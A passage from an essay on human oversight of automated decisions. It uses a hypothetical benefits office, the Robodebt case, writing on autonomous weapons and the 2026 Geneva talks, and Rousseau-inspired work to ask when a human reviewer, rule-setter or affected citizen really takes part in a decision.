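| EDPS paper (not law) | Can override without fear | Trained, expert where needed | Has what she needs to evaluate the decision | Enough to review properly | "Fitting intentions" |

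The ICO's condition about time concerns when the review happens, and none of the four legal tests sets a minimum review time. Still, the ICO's draft would exclude a 1.2-second review, because nobody could take the relevant data into account that quickly.

Only the EDPS paper covers the reviewer's aims, and it takes the idea of fitting intentions from Sterz and colleagues. Its example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records to find overpayments. Employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, and in theory had the power and understanding to stop wrong ones. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. The authority and competence that the legal tests require did not protect claimants when staff were working towards a different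 goal.

The EDPS also cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

Lawmakers have a good reason to leave aims out. Proving what Martin wanted when he clicked would be difficult, and if the law made his motives decisive, his manager might question him about them. But a court can examine the aims an office sets for its staff without asking what they were thinking. It can read the targets, find out whether rejections count against a caseworker, and compare the time allowed per file with the file's length. Requiring offices to disclose these things would have exposed Robodebt's targets and would show why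 Martin clears his queue the way he does.

### What a token signature is good for

Even if Martin never changes, his signature might still be worth having, because lawyers have long valued formalities that require no judgment about content. In a 1941 article on contracts, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that formalities such as seals and signed documents provide evidence of an agreement, make people pause before they commit, and give courts a simple sign that the parties meant to be bound.

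Martin's click does the first and last of these reasonably well. It fixes the moment when a draft becomes an award, so the office knows when to start paying and the applicant knows when she can appeal. It also leaves a record, though that record should read "released by Martin", not "assessed by Martin". The click no longer makes him pause, because he does it sixty times a day.

The click also slows the system down. Ten caseworkers like Martin release 600 awards a day. Suppose an update on Monday makes the program leave housing out of every draft, and the office discovers the fault on Wednesday evening. By then it has sent out 1,800 wrong awards, whereas a system working alone could have sent out the whole month's 12,000 on Monday night. But the office could get the same protection by limiting the program to 600 awards a day, which would be cheaper than employing ten people to click. The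 delay also makes applicants whose drafts are right wait longer for their money.

Naming a responsible person is the hardest of these benefits to replace with a setting. Someone who knows her name will be on an award may take more care over it, and the applicant has somebody to write to. This works well when the named person can do something about the result. If Helen, the official who tested the program for the April increases, had to sign for the program's performance every three months, she would have a reason to test it again and the authority to get it repaired.

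### The person nearest the machine

Martin's signature gives his employer someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as Elish puts it in a passage the EDPS quotes. This is roughly the reverse of a responsibility gap, because the blame falls on someone who had little control. An organisation can create a moral crumple zone while trying to close a responsibility gap, as the benefits office would if it made Martin answerable by contract for every award.

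The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 is a common example. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone, and they criticised Uber for doing too little to make sure its drivers paid attention. Only the driver faced a criminal charge. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have watched the road, so some of the blame was fair, but Uber had given her a long, dull task that people are known to do badly.

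Martin is in a similar position. He deserves some criticism for the family's wrong award, because he could have opened the file. The agency worker who began approving awards an hour after she arrived deserves almost none, yet her name would appear in the log the same way. The EDPS recommends that organisations investigating a failure ask why their procedures and tools allowed it, not only why the operator didn't stop it. In the benefits office, this would mean looking at the date of the rent figure and the daily target of sixty files before looking at Martin's conduct.

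These are objections to requiring formal approval from people who can't change what they are approving, and to treating approval as proof that they considered it, not to formal approvals in general. The office could keep Martin's click as a release step and separately record who set the standard, who tested the program and who decided how many files a caseworker must clear. An investigator could then start with several people, of whom Martin would not be the most important.

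### Justifying the system first

Green thinks this problem starts before anyone signs anything. He would let governments use algorithms but not let the algorithms decide alone. He proposes shifting the main burden, in two stages, from the person who reviews each case to the institution that wants to use the system.

First, the agency must explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for this decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or can't be trusted, the agency may not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency must also provide evidence that its planned oversight will work and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Second, it must publish this justification, which must pass a democratic review before the agency may use the algorithm.

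Under this proposal, the benefits office could not just state that a caseworker checks every award. It would have to run a trial, perhaps with planted errors, and report how many the caseworkers caught at sixty files a day. If they caught hardly any, the office would have to change the job or drop the claim. It would also have to say what the caseworkers are for. Green notes that officials who deal with the public must apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to individual circumstances, and that this conflict has no objective solution. The office should show that it has people like Nadia if it wants consistency, or that someone like Ruth can use discretion if it wants that instead.

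British law already contains parts of this. In a case brought by Edward Bridges, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Bridges did not have to prove bias. Sargeant and colleagues add that the duty already applies when a public body buys a system. Central government departments must also publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, in a register that listed more than 100 systems by November 2025. But publication doesn't require anyone's approval, and the equality duty covers discrimination but doesn't require Martin to read the files.

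Green's proposal has drawbacks. While a trial runs, applicants continue to suffer any errors in the old process that the new system would have corrected. A good result can also go out of date, because caseworkers may check carefully during a trial and less carefully two years later. The office would therefore have to repeat the test, as the EDPS recommends in the form of regular external audits of how far operators depend on the system.

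The democratic review could itself become a token signature. Councillors might receive a 200-page justification, written by the agency that wants the system, as the last item on a long agenda. Like Martin, they would then be approving something without having read the document in front of them. But they would have one system to approve, while he has sixty awards to approve before five o'clock, so they could reasonably spend weeks on it. They could also send back a poor justification without leaving anybody short of rent that month, because the office would usually carry on with its existing process.

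## Can people decide in advance by setting a system's aims and limits?

Nobody could read 12,000 files a month as closely as Ruth reads hers. The office might do better to have someone set the terms for all awards than to have people judge each one. Helen, the official who tested the program for the April increases, did roughly this. She is accountable for awards she never saw, but it is less clear that she decided them. That depends on how far a person can intend results in advance by setting the aims and limits in a system's *standing instructions*.

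### Extending a will and handing it over

The most detailed defence of deciding in advance concerns weapons. In an article published online by *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025, Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology argues that a weapon can extend its user's will even if nobody can guide or stop it after launch.

One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A responsible commander therefore keeps it away from farmland, or sends it at night, when enemy tanks may be out but farmers are not. She can set it to fire only when all its sensors indicate a tank, switch off the vibration sensor where soft ground would muffle a tank, and load a list of markings that identify objects it must never strike. Some limits come from the hardware,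 since a weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away.

Wood holds that if a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map and sends a weapon to do so, the weapon strikes each one because the soldier willed it. He calls such a weapon a *will-extending* system. The user must know the system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and must know how to narrow the possible results. A mistake doesn't show that the soldier lacked control. If the weapon hits a bulldozer despite his precautions, he is like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from, knowing there might be civilians inside.

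With a *will-offloading* system, the machine makes a recommendation and the person defers to it. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets. He thinks that people who simply defer to it have no meaningful control, even if they make every final choice to strike, but that good design and training can prevent this. By his distinction, Martin has handed over his will even though every award needs his click, while Helen has extended hers to awards that no human looked at. This reverses the common assumption that people have more control the closer they are to the result.

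Wood explains the difference partly by the order of events. Someone who launches a weapon he can't recall has to think the attack through beforehand, whereas a reviewer starts only after a recommendation appears on the screen. The order probably helps, but it doesn't by itself determine whether someone takes part in the decision. Ruth still decides even though she sees the draft first, and a commander could copy last week's settings as thoughtlessly as Martin clicks. If software had suggested the settings, one careless approval would cover every vehicle in the square.

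Wood also says that a man who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and uses it with gross negligence. That may be the right way to hold him responsible, but he has decided only to fire, not where the bullets should land. Control over a tool isn't enough for someone to have decided a result in advance, and Wood's requirement of foresight matters more.

### Limits that someone can change

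Baum and Laux use a more general term for what Helen does, *anticipatory* oversight. The overseer judges whether the whole range of decisions open to the system is narrow enough, whereas someone who watches the system as it runs, or reads its logs afterwards, judges whether a particular decision was acceptable. Helen did this when she chose which households the program must not handle by itself.

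Baum and Laux set three conditions to keep this definition from covering all software design, since every programmer limits what a program can later do. The person must act while the system is in service, set limits for the particular setting where it is used, and be able to look at what it has done and revise those limits. They consider the last condition the most important. If a contract fixed Helen's list of exceptions for as long as the office used the program, she would have helped to design the program but would not be overseeing it.

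They add that setting limits does not make a person a necessary part of any single decision. When Ruth stops an award and has the rent corrected, the new award exists because of her. Helen instead shapes the process that produces thousands of awards, much as Rousseau's citizens make a law and leave magistrates to apply it. So even if she can be said to decide in advance, she decides on a rule rather than on individual awards.

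Standing instructions need an aim as well as limits. Her limits could be tight and still not include any decision about what people should get. A cap of 900 pounds per award prevents some expensive mistakes, but it doesn't settle whether a family should get 520 pounds or 90.

### Two instructions

Suppose Helen can tell the program either to "pay awards under these rules and refer these exceptions" or to "pay whatever the system judges right". Under the first instruction, the rules give a household its rent, less 40 pence for every pound it earns above 500 pounds a month. The program must refer a file to a caseworker if two records show different rents, there is no written tenancy agreement, or the members of the household have changed.

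Take a family that pays 640 pounds in rent and earned 800 pounds last month. Under the first instruction, Helen can work out the award on paper before the program runs:

640 − 0.4 × (800 − 500) = 520.

If the program pays 470 pounds, it has departed from the first instruction, and she can prove it. She could never prove a departure from the second instruction, because an award of 520 pounds, 470 pounds or nothing would comply as long as it was the system's answer. The second instruction has the same defect as Martin's clicking, since no figure could conflict with either.

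Helen's instruction still settles who will decide, and she might have good evidence that the system's answers are better than any rules she could write. A patient can sensibly make the same kind of decision by telling a surgeon to do whatever seems best once the operation is under way. But Helen has not decided what any family will get, and the office shouldn't tell families that she has.

Rousseau claimed that nobody can will today whatever another person will want tomorrow. If we can apply this to officials as well as peoples, it distinguishes the two instructions in the same way. Helen has the rules in front of her when she adopts the first instruction, while the second is like Martin resolving in January to approve every later draft.

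Helen would be accepting answers that don't exist yet, even if software has no will and she therefore isn't submitting to anybody. The supplier could also retrain the system for its own purposes. Wood's soldier, by contrast, knows before the launch what he wants destroyed and where. He would be in Helen's position if he told the weapon to attack whatever it classed as a threat.

### Cases nobody thought of

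Helen can will the award of 520 pounds to a family she has never heard of, because the family fits a description she has considered and her reasons for the rule apply to them. Similarly, a voter can support help for low-income households without knowing which households will receive it.

But suppose this family usually earns 400 pounds a month, and the figure was 800 only because an employer paid two months' wages at once. In a normal month there would be no deduction, so the family is 120 pounds short. The award follows Helen's rule exactly, but if she saw the file, she would say this wasn't what she meant. She may be to blame for not thinking of it, though she did not intend this family to lose 120 pounds.

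Wood describes a similar case with a thermostat that adjusts itself to how warm he feels. He is wearing a thick sweater, so it cools his office, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood uses the case to argue against the tracking condition, because the thermostat doesn't respond to his moral reason to keep the colleague warm. He says the thermostat was still under his control and that he was at fault for forgetting. He seems right about the blame, but it would be odd to say he had decided that the colleague should sit in the cold.

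Helen can reduce the number of such cases by testing her rules on old files, but she can't get rid of them. If she checks *n* randomly chosen files and finds nothing to object to, the highest error rate *p* that she should still take seriously is roughly the one at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 clean files, the rate of bad awards could still be about 3 in 1,000, or 36 in a month of 12,000. She might reasonably accept that risk, as Wood's soldier accepts the risk of hitting a bulldozer. She would then have willed a rule with known dangers, and the 36 families would need a way to reach someone who can correct their awards.

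The list of exceptions helps only with problems that somebody foresaw. The woman who rents a friend's spare room would reach a caseworker, because Helen listed missing tenancy agreements, but the family with the double wages would not. Helen could add an instruction to refer any file that looks unlike the ones she tested, but the system would then have to judge which files those are.

Review therefore has to continue after the program starts. If Helen reads the complaints and a sample of awards each month, she will eventually find a family whose employer paid two months at once. If she then leaves the rule as it is, she confirms it, as Rousseau's people confirm an old law, and later awards of that kind are her decisions in a way the first was not. Leaving the rule alone would not confirm it if she never checked how it was working.

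How soon a person must be able to revise an instruction depends on how fast the facts change. If every rent changes once a year and the changes are spread evenly, an instruction that fixes the rents in January will have about half of them wrong by July. Nobody can recall Wood's weapon, but its user commits himself for only one night, so there is less time for the facts to change or for him to change his mind. Making a program impossible to revise for three years would need a much stronger justification.

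Most real instructions would fall between Helen's two. She could tell the system to pay what it judges right, as long as the award is within 50 pounds of the figure the rules give. The family that earned 800 pounds would then get between 470 and 570 pounds, so Helen would have settled most of the award and left the rest to the system. Over a month, the part left to the system could still add up to 600,000 pounds.

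### When nobody can foresee the steps

This all assumes a program that does one kind of job. DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that military AI is moving towards general-purpose tools, and towards AI agents that take the initiative and change their approach as circumstances change. He thinks this makes it harder even to say which decision a human is supposed to be in the loop for. He describes an intelligence analyst who has to list ten priority targets in an area and writes careful instructions for an AI system to help. She controls what she asks for, but he considers her control an illusion if the system's developers don't understand how it generates the list.

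Helen would have the same difficulty if she told an agent to "clear the backlog of appeals fairly by Friday". The instruction states an aim and a deadline, so people could judge afterwards that the agent had failed. But she couldn't say beforehand which files it would reopen, whom it would write to or what it would count as fair.

Longer tasks make this worse. Suppose the agent has a 0.99 probability of doing what Helen intended at each step, the steps are independent, and nobody corrects it. The chance that it does what she intended at all 100 steps of a task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With a probability of 0.999 per step, it is about 90 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can notice their own mistakes and a single wrong assumption can ruin every later step. But they show why Helen can't infer from good results on short tasks that she can foresee the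 result of a long one.

DiNapoli's partial answer is that people can learn how a system behaves by testing it, even if they can't explain its inner workings, just as Kepler could describe how the planets move decades before Newton explained why. This works well for a program that does the same job every day. It works less well for agents, because people give them new tasks, partly to avoid working out the steps themselves.

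Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may remain workable for agents that act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to watch. They leave the full argument to later work, but the benefits office shows how it might go. Helen could let the agent read files and draft letters but not send them, give it only 50 appeals, and have its access end on Friday. If the payment system rejects the agent's requests, she can know that it can't pay anybody without predicting what it will do. Like the five-mile range of Wood's weapon, such a limit works whatever the agent does. An instruction not to send letters gives her less assurance, because the agent has to interpret it correctly and follow it.

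These limits make the agent safer, but they mostly just rule out certain actions. Within the 50 appeals, the agent still chooses which arguments to accept. Helen could make some of those choices herself by splitting the task into stages. The agent would first list the grounds for appeal, she would decide how to treat each one, and the agent would then draft the replies. She could predict the result of each stage much better than the result of the whole task. The office would lose some of the speed it bought the agent for, which may be worthwhile for appeals but not for sorting the post.

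Systems that keep learning pose a further problem. Wood would not allow weapons that keep learning in the field. He assumes that people have ultimate control over the program, and such learning would undermine that control. In the benefits office, a system that retrained itself every night on the latest approvals could turn Helen's first instruction into her second without anyone changing its wording. Wood's own thermostat seems to be an exception to his rule, since he lets it use machine learning to get better at sensing how warm he feels. Perhaps the difference is that it learns only how to reach a temperature he has chosen. A benefits program could similarly learn to read bad handwriting on tenancy agreements, as long as it didn't also change what it counts as rent.

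### Many hands

Helen writes the rules, tests them and reviews the results, but in an army different people do these jobs. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes human control as a series of judgements by three groups. Developers choose the training data and design the screens. Commanders decide whether to use a weapon, where, for how long and against which targets. Operators guide and watch the weapon, and stop it if necessary.

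Public debate focuses on the operators, who in some ways have the least control of the three. They get tired, trust the machine too readily and can't keep up with its speed. According to Just Security, the limits a commander sets can have more effect than a last-minute intervention. But commanders rarely know everything about how a system will perform, especially against an enemy who adapts to it.

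DiNapoli defines human control as generally meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" a system's outcomes. People can do this by designing and testing the system, operating it or supervising it, and he thinks that less involvement in one role requires more in another. He compares this to a father walking towards a busy road with his own child and a neighbour's. The father has spent years teaching his own child to stop at the kerb, but he may have to take the other child's hand. DiNapoli likens testing a weapon thoroughly to those years of teaching. He reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross is not convinced that control during development and deployment can make up for having little or none when the weapon selects and attacks its targets.

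The father's case is easier because he holds all the relevant knowledge himself. In DiNapoli's military example, that knowledge is divided among several people. A commander orders a drone to attack a man in his thirties who is wearing a blue hat, and the drone strikes a civilian. If several men fit the description, or the real target wasn't wearing a hat, DiNapoli would look first to the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, he would look to the people who developed and tested it.

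We can add to his example that the developers knew the drone confuses colours at dusk and the commander knew the attack would happen at dusk, but neither told the other. Together they had the knowledge needed to foresee an attack on a man in a yellow hat, but nobody was in a position to foresee it. Judgements by many people add up to a decision about the result only if somebody brings them together. Just Security urges states to specify who exercises judgement, when and where. States would also need to specify who makes sure that the developers' warnings reach the commander.

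Organisations also tend to forget the early judgements once something has gone wrong. In August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. In its first investigation the navy blamed the crew, and it later charged the captain with homicide. But federal accident investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the crew was using, other stations could take over the steering without the helmsman's agreement. DiNapoli cites a report that none of the people who developed or installed the system had faced any known consequences.

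Wood also points out that the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy covers weapons but not software that only proposes targets. If he is right that people hand over their will most easily to recommendations, the directive leaves out the software for which rules about human judgement may matter most.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments could also set some of these limits by treaty. The Red Cross wants a binding agreement that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would turn something like Wood's requirement of foresight into law. According to Wood, the UN's expert group has replaced the phrase "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The group's 2025 draft required that the people responsible for using a weapon be able to adequately predict, trace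 and explain its effects.

In November 2026, governments met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for a legally binding deal that year, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), governments ended the conference on 21 November by agreeing to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, but did not commit to binding rules.

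Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will now draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. For now, beyond what the existing laws of war require, each state decides how tightly its commanders must limit such a weapon before they launch it.

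## Whose participation counts, the official's or that of the people affected?

Ruth, Martin, Nadia and Helen all work for the benefits office. The applicant, who rents her friend's spare room, filled in a form, attached her bank statements and waited. Ruth saw that the office's standard left the applicant with nothing for housing and asked the policy team to change it. Nobody would have asked if Ruth had been on holiday, and even with Ruth's request, the applicant had no say in what counts as proof of rent.

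Rousseau held that people subject to laws remain free only if they took part in making them. An official's good judgement doesn't meet this condition. Applicants whose caseworker gets every file right are like the subjects of a good king. They get what they should, but this depends on someone else's will, and the next caseworker may be worse.

### The applicant's side of the desk

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, makes a related complaint about research on human oversight, which usually centres on the professional who uses the system. Researchers ask whether a judge, doctor or caseworker follows the software too readily, and whether a better interface would make them think harder. Ji accepts that these are real problems, but argues that even if the caseworker judges soundly, the applicant may have no chance to understand, question or reshape the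 decision.

The description fits many of the studies, though Ji doesn't count them. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight all concern the overseer, and an office could satisfy tracking and tracing without speaking to an applicant. The description fits data protection law less well, because that law lets people contest some automated decisions and ask for human review.

Ji takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for choices that change the person making them, are hard to reverse, and leave her aware of the life she gave up. Someone *drifts* when she takes one small step after another until she is committed to a course she never faced as a choice. Ji worries that AI systems can preserve the outward signs of opting while people drift. The paper's main example is a security guard in Guangdong who came to believe in a publishing contract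 that a chatbot had made up, a very different setting from a benefits office.

Most awards are not choices of this kind either. An extra 12 pounds a month in April is unlikely to change anyone's life. But the woman in the spare room has just left her husband, and her award, which includes nothing for housing, arrives while she is finding out whether she can live alone. If she takes it to mean that the state doesn't help people in her position, she may give up the room and go back to him, and the office would record only that she withdrew her claim.

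Ji proposes three duties that would help the woman. The office should be honest about what its system can't determine, so it should write "we found no written agreement" and not "you have no housing costs". It should allow for people who have few advisers and little margin for error. And it should help restore lost alternatives as well as correct wrong payments. If she wins an appeal after seven months, 2,100 pounds in back payments won't get the room back if her friend has let it to someone else, so the office might also have to help her find another.

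These duties would protect her, but none of them gives her a part in writing the rules. Ji also cites a warning from research on participation that consulting people without giving them authority can merely make a system look legitimate.

### What writers on AI take from Rousseau

Some writers have used Rousseau to ask what authority people should have over AI, and they disagree about whether a machine could stand in for the people. Kim (2024) makes the boldest claim in *Political AI and the General Will of Rousseau*, suggesting that an AI system could take on the role of the general will in making laws. Kim thinks majority voting can't fully express the general will because it neglects minorities and rewards partisanship, and that an AI system could gather far more opinions, weigh them without party loyalty and find policies that everyone could accept. Kim mentions ROBAMA, a program said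 to survey more than 5,000 opinions a day. Kim also sees dangers in biased data, in a few companies or a government controlling that data, and in reasoning nobody can check, and calls for explainable systems and an independent supervisor.

Explainable systems and cleaner data would not solve the main problem. Five thousand opinions a day add up to what Rousseau called the will of all, which Kim rightly warns readers not to confuse with the general will. But Rousseau's citizens discover the general will by counting votes, so he can't have thought that voting was incompatible with it. He also denies that people can transfer their will to anyone else. A system that worked out excellent laws from everybody's data might suit the role of his Legislator, who drafts laws for a people but may not enact them.

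Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, uses the same distinction but comes close to the opposite conclusion. Developers often give AI systems values by asking many people which of two answers they prefer, then training the system on the choices. Dai objects that this turns individual preferences into general rules, although what people prefer in a single case may not be what they want for everybody. Suppose the office trained its program by showing residents pairs of awards and asking which looked right. A homeowner might choose the award without rent because she saw no tenancy agreement in the file, yet vote against a rule that every lodger must have one, and the office would record only her choice.

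Dai reads Rousseau as saying that people actively help create the general will and are not just "data generators" for it. On this reading, a collective decision becomes legitimate when people recommit to it, including those who first wanted something else. Dai therefore recommends treating an AI system as the outcome of a political process and asking who took part, instead of asking whether the system is ethical in the way a person might be. Dai admits that continuous participation is hard to achieve, and that the people developers consult can seldom contribute more than their preferences.

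Kim and Dai differ because they read the general will differently, and Rousseau's text gives some support to both readings. Kim treats it mainly as a moral standard, so an impartial calculation might find it, while Dai treats it as something people do together. But even if it is a standard, Rousseau requires the citizens to declare it, which fits Dai's proposal better than Kim's.

Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, asks what a people needs to form a general will. He thinks automated systems controlled by a few large technology companies are eroding it by moving public debate into private hands, individualising people's practices, weakening personal and collective will, and creating a risk of technological despotism.

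The second of these could affect the benefits office even with no technology giant involved. Rousseau thought people judge a common rule fairly because each person takes the word "each" to mean himself. If a system worked out a separate formula for every applicant, applicants would have no common rule to judge, and two neighbours who compared awards would learn nothing about whether either award was fair.

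Tallent proposes starting with education and media coverage of AI, through which a general will could form again. Public platforms would then let people express that will, and finally a renewed social contract would give the public a part in choices about AI. This order seems right, because a platform that collected opinions before people understood the question would give Kim's system more data without bringing people any closer to a common judgement.

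Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, test the use of AI in government against the theories of Rousseau and four others. They ask whether the authority behind it follows proper procedures and meets moral standards, and whether the people under that authority recognize it and have consented. They find that the use of AI in government falls short under all five theories, though for different reasons, and recommend combining one demand from each. The last column of the table applies these demands to the benefits office.

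| Theorist | What Chung and Schiff take from him | What the benefits office might do |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | A named authority answers for the system | Put Helen's name on the award letters |
| Locke | Decisions that affect rights are reversible | Keep paying the old award during an appeal |
| Rousseau | People help to write the rules | Review the standard with applicants before using it |
| Rawls | Officials test results for fairness and correct them | Compare awards to lodgers and tenants |
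| Nozick | People have a practical alternative | Let applicants choose an award drafted by a caseworker |

The list is useful, but the demands can conflict. Applicants and other residents might agree on a rule that treats lodgers worse than tenants, which would meet Rousseau's demand but not Rawls's. Chung and Schiff don't rank the demands. They also want governments to measure whether affected communities believe a system is fair. That could reveal problems, but believing a system is fair is a poor substitute for taking part in it. People accept AI systems more readily when a human is involved, so the office might improve its score just by employing Martin.

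### Ticking a box

Suppose the policy team turns down Ruth's request, so lodgers still need a written agreement. The woman in the spare room could take part by consenting to the decision, contesting it or helping to set the rules.

The office could ask for her consent by adding a box to the application form that says "I agree that a computer program will draft my award." If she has to tick it to get any money, her tick shows only that she needs money. Chung and Schiff make this point about tacit consent, the kind we infer from what people do. Locke thought people consent to a government by using what it provides, but he assumed they could leave. When people have to accept an automated decision to get welfare, nobody can infer from their applying that they agree to it.

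Rousseau accepts silence as consent only when people are free to object, so Chung and Schiff slightly overstate his view when they say he rejects tacit consent altogether. An applicant who can't realistically refuse doesn't have that freedom, so her silence doesn't count as consent on either reading.

The office could make her consent real by letting her choose a caseworker's draft instead, with no added delay or loss of money. But the caseworker would apply the same standard, and she would still get nothing for rent. She would have chosen who handles her file but had no influence on what they do with it.

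Consent to a process is more promising than consent to a result. Dai gives the example of a voter who dislikes the outcome of an election but had agreed to decide by majority. An applicant could accept an award she thinks is too low because she accepts how the office reached it. But unlike the voter, who had a vote, the applicant has no part in the process she is agreeing to.

Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to. Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society. If they didn't know whether they would own a house or rent a spare room, they would probably accept bank statements as proof of rent, which is a reason to think the standard unfair. But Helen could do this thought experiment alone in her office, so it doesn't give the applicant any part in the decision. Nozick also denied that an imagined agreement permits anyone to impose an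 arrangement on real people.

### Appealing

Contesting the award gives the woman more influence. She can point out that the law helps anyone who has to pay rent, and that the office's standard is narrower. If the appeal panel agrees, she gets her 300 pounds a month.

Her success might not help anyone else. Suppose 240 of the month's 12,000 applicants are in her position and 5 per cent of them appeal, the share Cigna expected to appeal its denials. If all twelve win, the other 228 still have nothing for housing. If the panel's ruling binds the office in later cases, the next month's 240 will benefit too. Even then, the appellants will only have removed a rule. The policy team will write its replacement, and might ask for a letter from the friend's landlord, which would be just as hard to get.

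Research on *recourse* tries to help people at an earlier stage by telling them what they could change to get a different result. The office's letter might say that a written agreement would have brought the woman 300 pounds a month. That is useful if her friend will sign one, but the friend probably won't if her own lease forbids lodgers. Ji notes that later work looks for changes people can actually make, but objects that recourse usually begins after somebody else has set the standard. The letter would explain how to meet the standard but give the woman no part in deciding whether it is a good one.

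By Rousseau's test, a right to contest is necessary but insufficient for treating the silence of the other 228 applicants as acceptance. Even with that right, their silence is weak evidence, because they may not know about it or may be too tired to use it.

### Writing the standard

Of the three, only helping to set the rules has the form Rousseau requires. Chung and Schiff suggest that before a government introduces an AI tool for welfare eligibility, recipients, caseworkers and technologists could review its decision rules together. If the office had done this, someone might have asked how a lodger is supposed to prove her rent. The participants would need to see the question before the policy team drafted an answer, and be able to propose answers of their own. Otherwise they would be in the same weak position as a caseworker who can only approve or reject.

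Rousseau's theory doesn't support giving the woman a vote on her own award, because the general will can't be applied to single cases. She should be able to give evidence and object, but an official should decide. Her claim to be an author concerns the general rule, which applies to her and everybody else who pays rent.

It is less clear who else should help write that rule. Claimants alone would be one of the partial associations that Rousseau distrusted, groups with an interest of their own. They might make proof of rent too easy, because other people would pay for the mistakes. Rousseau would prefer no such groups or, failing that, many of roughly equal size. On that view, the office should ask residents of every kind what proof any of them should have to give.

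But a homeowner with a secure job may not expect to claim help with rent. She won't take "each" to mean herself when she votes on the rule, and may not notice if it makes claims too hard to prove. Rousseau's argument for the fairness of general rules is therefore weaker when most voters think a rule will never apply to them. That is a reason to guarantee some of the places, but not all, to claimants, since they know what the rule will do.

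Even this arrangement does not meet his standard, because he requires the whole people to make the law and a workshop includes only a few of them.

### Too many people

Critics of participation can quote Rousseau in support. In the chapter *Deputies or Representatives*, he doubts that a people can keep exercising its sovereign rights "unless the city is very small". He recalls that some citizens in Rome had to vote from the roofs of buildings. He suggests that the Greeks could spend their days in the public square because slaves did their work. He denies that this justifies slavery, but he offers modern peoples no other way to find the time.

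A benefits office can consult the people affected more easily than a Roman assembly could if it asks them about rules instead of individual cases. It makes 12,000 awards a month but might change its standard only five times a year. A panel of 24 people could discuss five changes properly, and the office could pay them for their time so that people with two jobs or small children could attend.

A small panel will miss unusual situations, however. In the example, 2 per cent of applicants rent without a written agreement. If the office drew all 24 members by lot from its applicants, the chance that none of them was in that position would be

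0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62.

To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the panel would need about 150 members. Showing the panel the month's appeals would be cheaper. Twelve appeals about lodgers would alert it to the problem even if no member had ever rented a spare room. Contesting a decision and setting the rules therefore work better together than either does alone.

Of the applicants, only those on the panel would take part. Rousseau holds that nobody's will can stand in for another's, and choosing the panel by lot doesn't change that. The office could let everyone vote on what the panel proposes, perhaps through one of Tallent's platforms. Online voting is cheap, and Rousseau didn't require long public discussion, since he wanted informed citizens to judge separately. But keeping thousands of people informed about proof of rent would cost the office much more than counting their votes.

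Officials may reply that hardly anyone would vote, but Rousseau says that under a bad government nobody bothers to go to the assembly, because people foresee that the general will won't prevail there. If an office had ignored its last three panels, low turnout would not show that applicants don't care. Low turnout would be better evidence of indifference if the office had changed its standard after each panel.

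### The voters' mandate

The policy team could also say that the woman has already taken part, because voters elected the parliament that passed the law, a minister answers to parliament for the office, and the team carries out the minister's instructions. Nobody elected the panel, so if it overruled the team, 24 residents would be setting aside the wishes of millions of voters.

Rousseau supports half of this reply, since he wanted officials to represent the people in applying the law. The woman therefore has no claim to sit beside Ruth while Ruth applies it. But in *Deputies or Representatives* he declares void any law that the people have not ratified in person. He would not accept a mandate that begins with an elected parliament, and by his standard hardly any modern state has laws.

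Most people will reject that conclusion and accept that elected representatives can make law. The policy team's mandate then depends on what parliament decided. In the example, parliament gave help to anyone who has to pay rent and left officials to find out who does. The team can fairly say that every such law needs rules of evidence and that parliament can't write them all.

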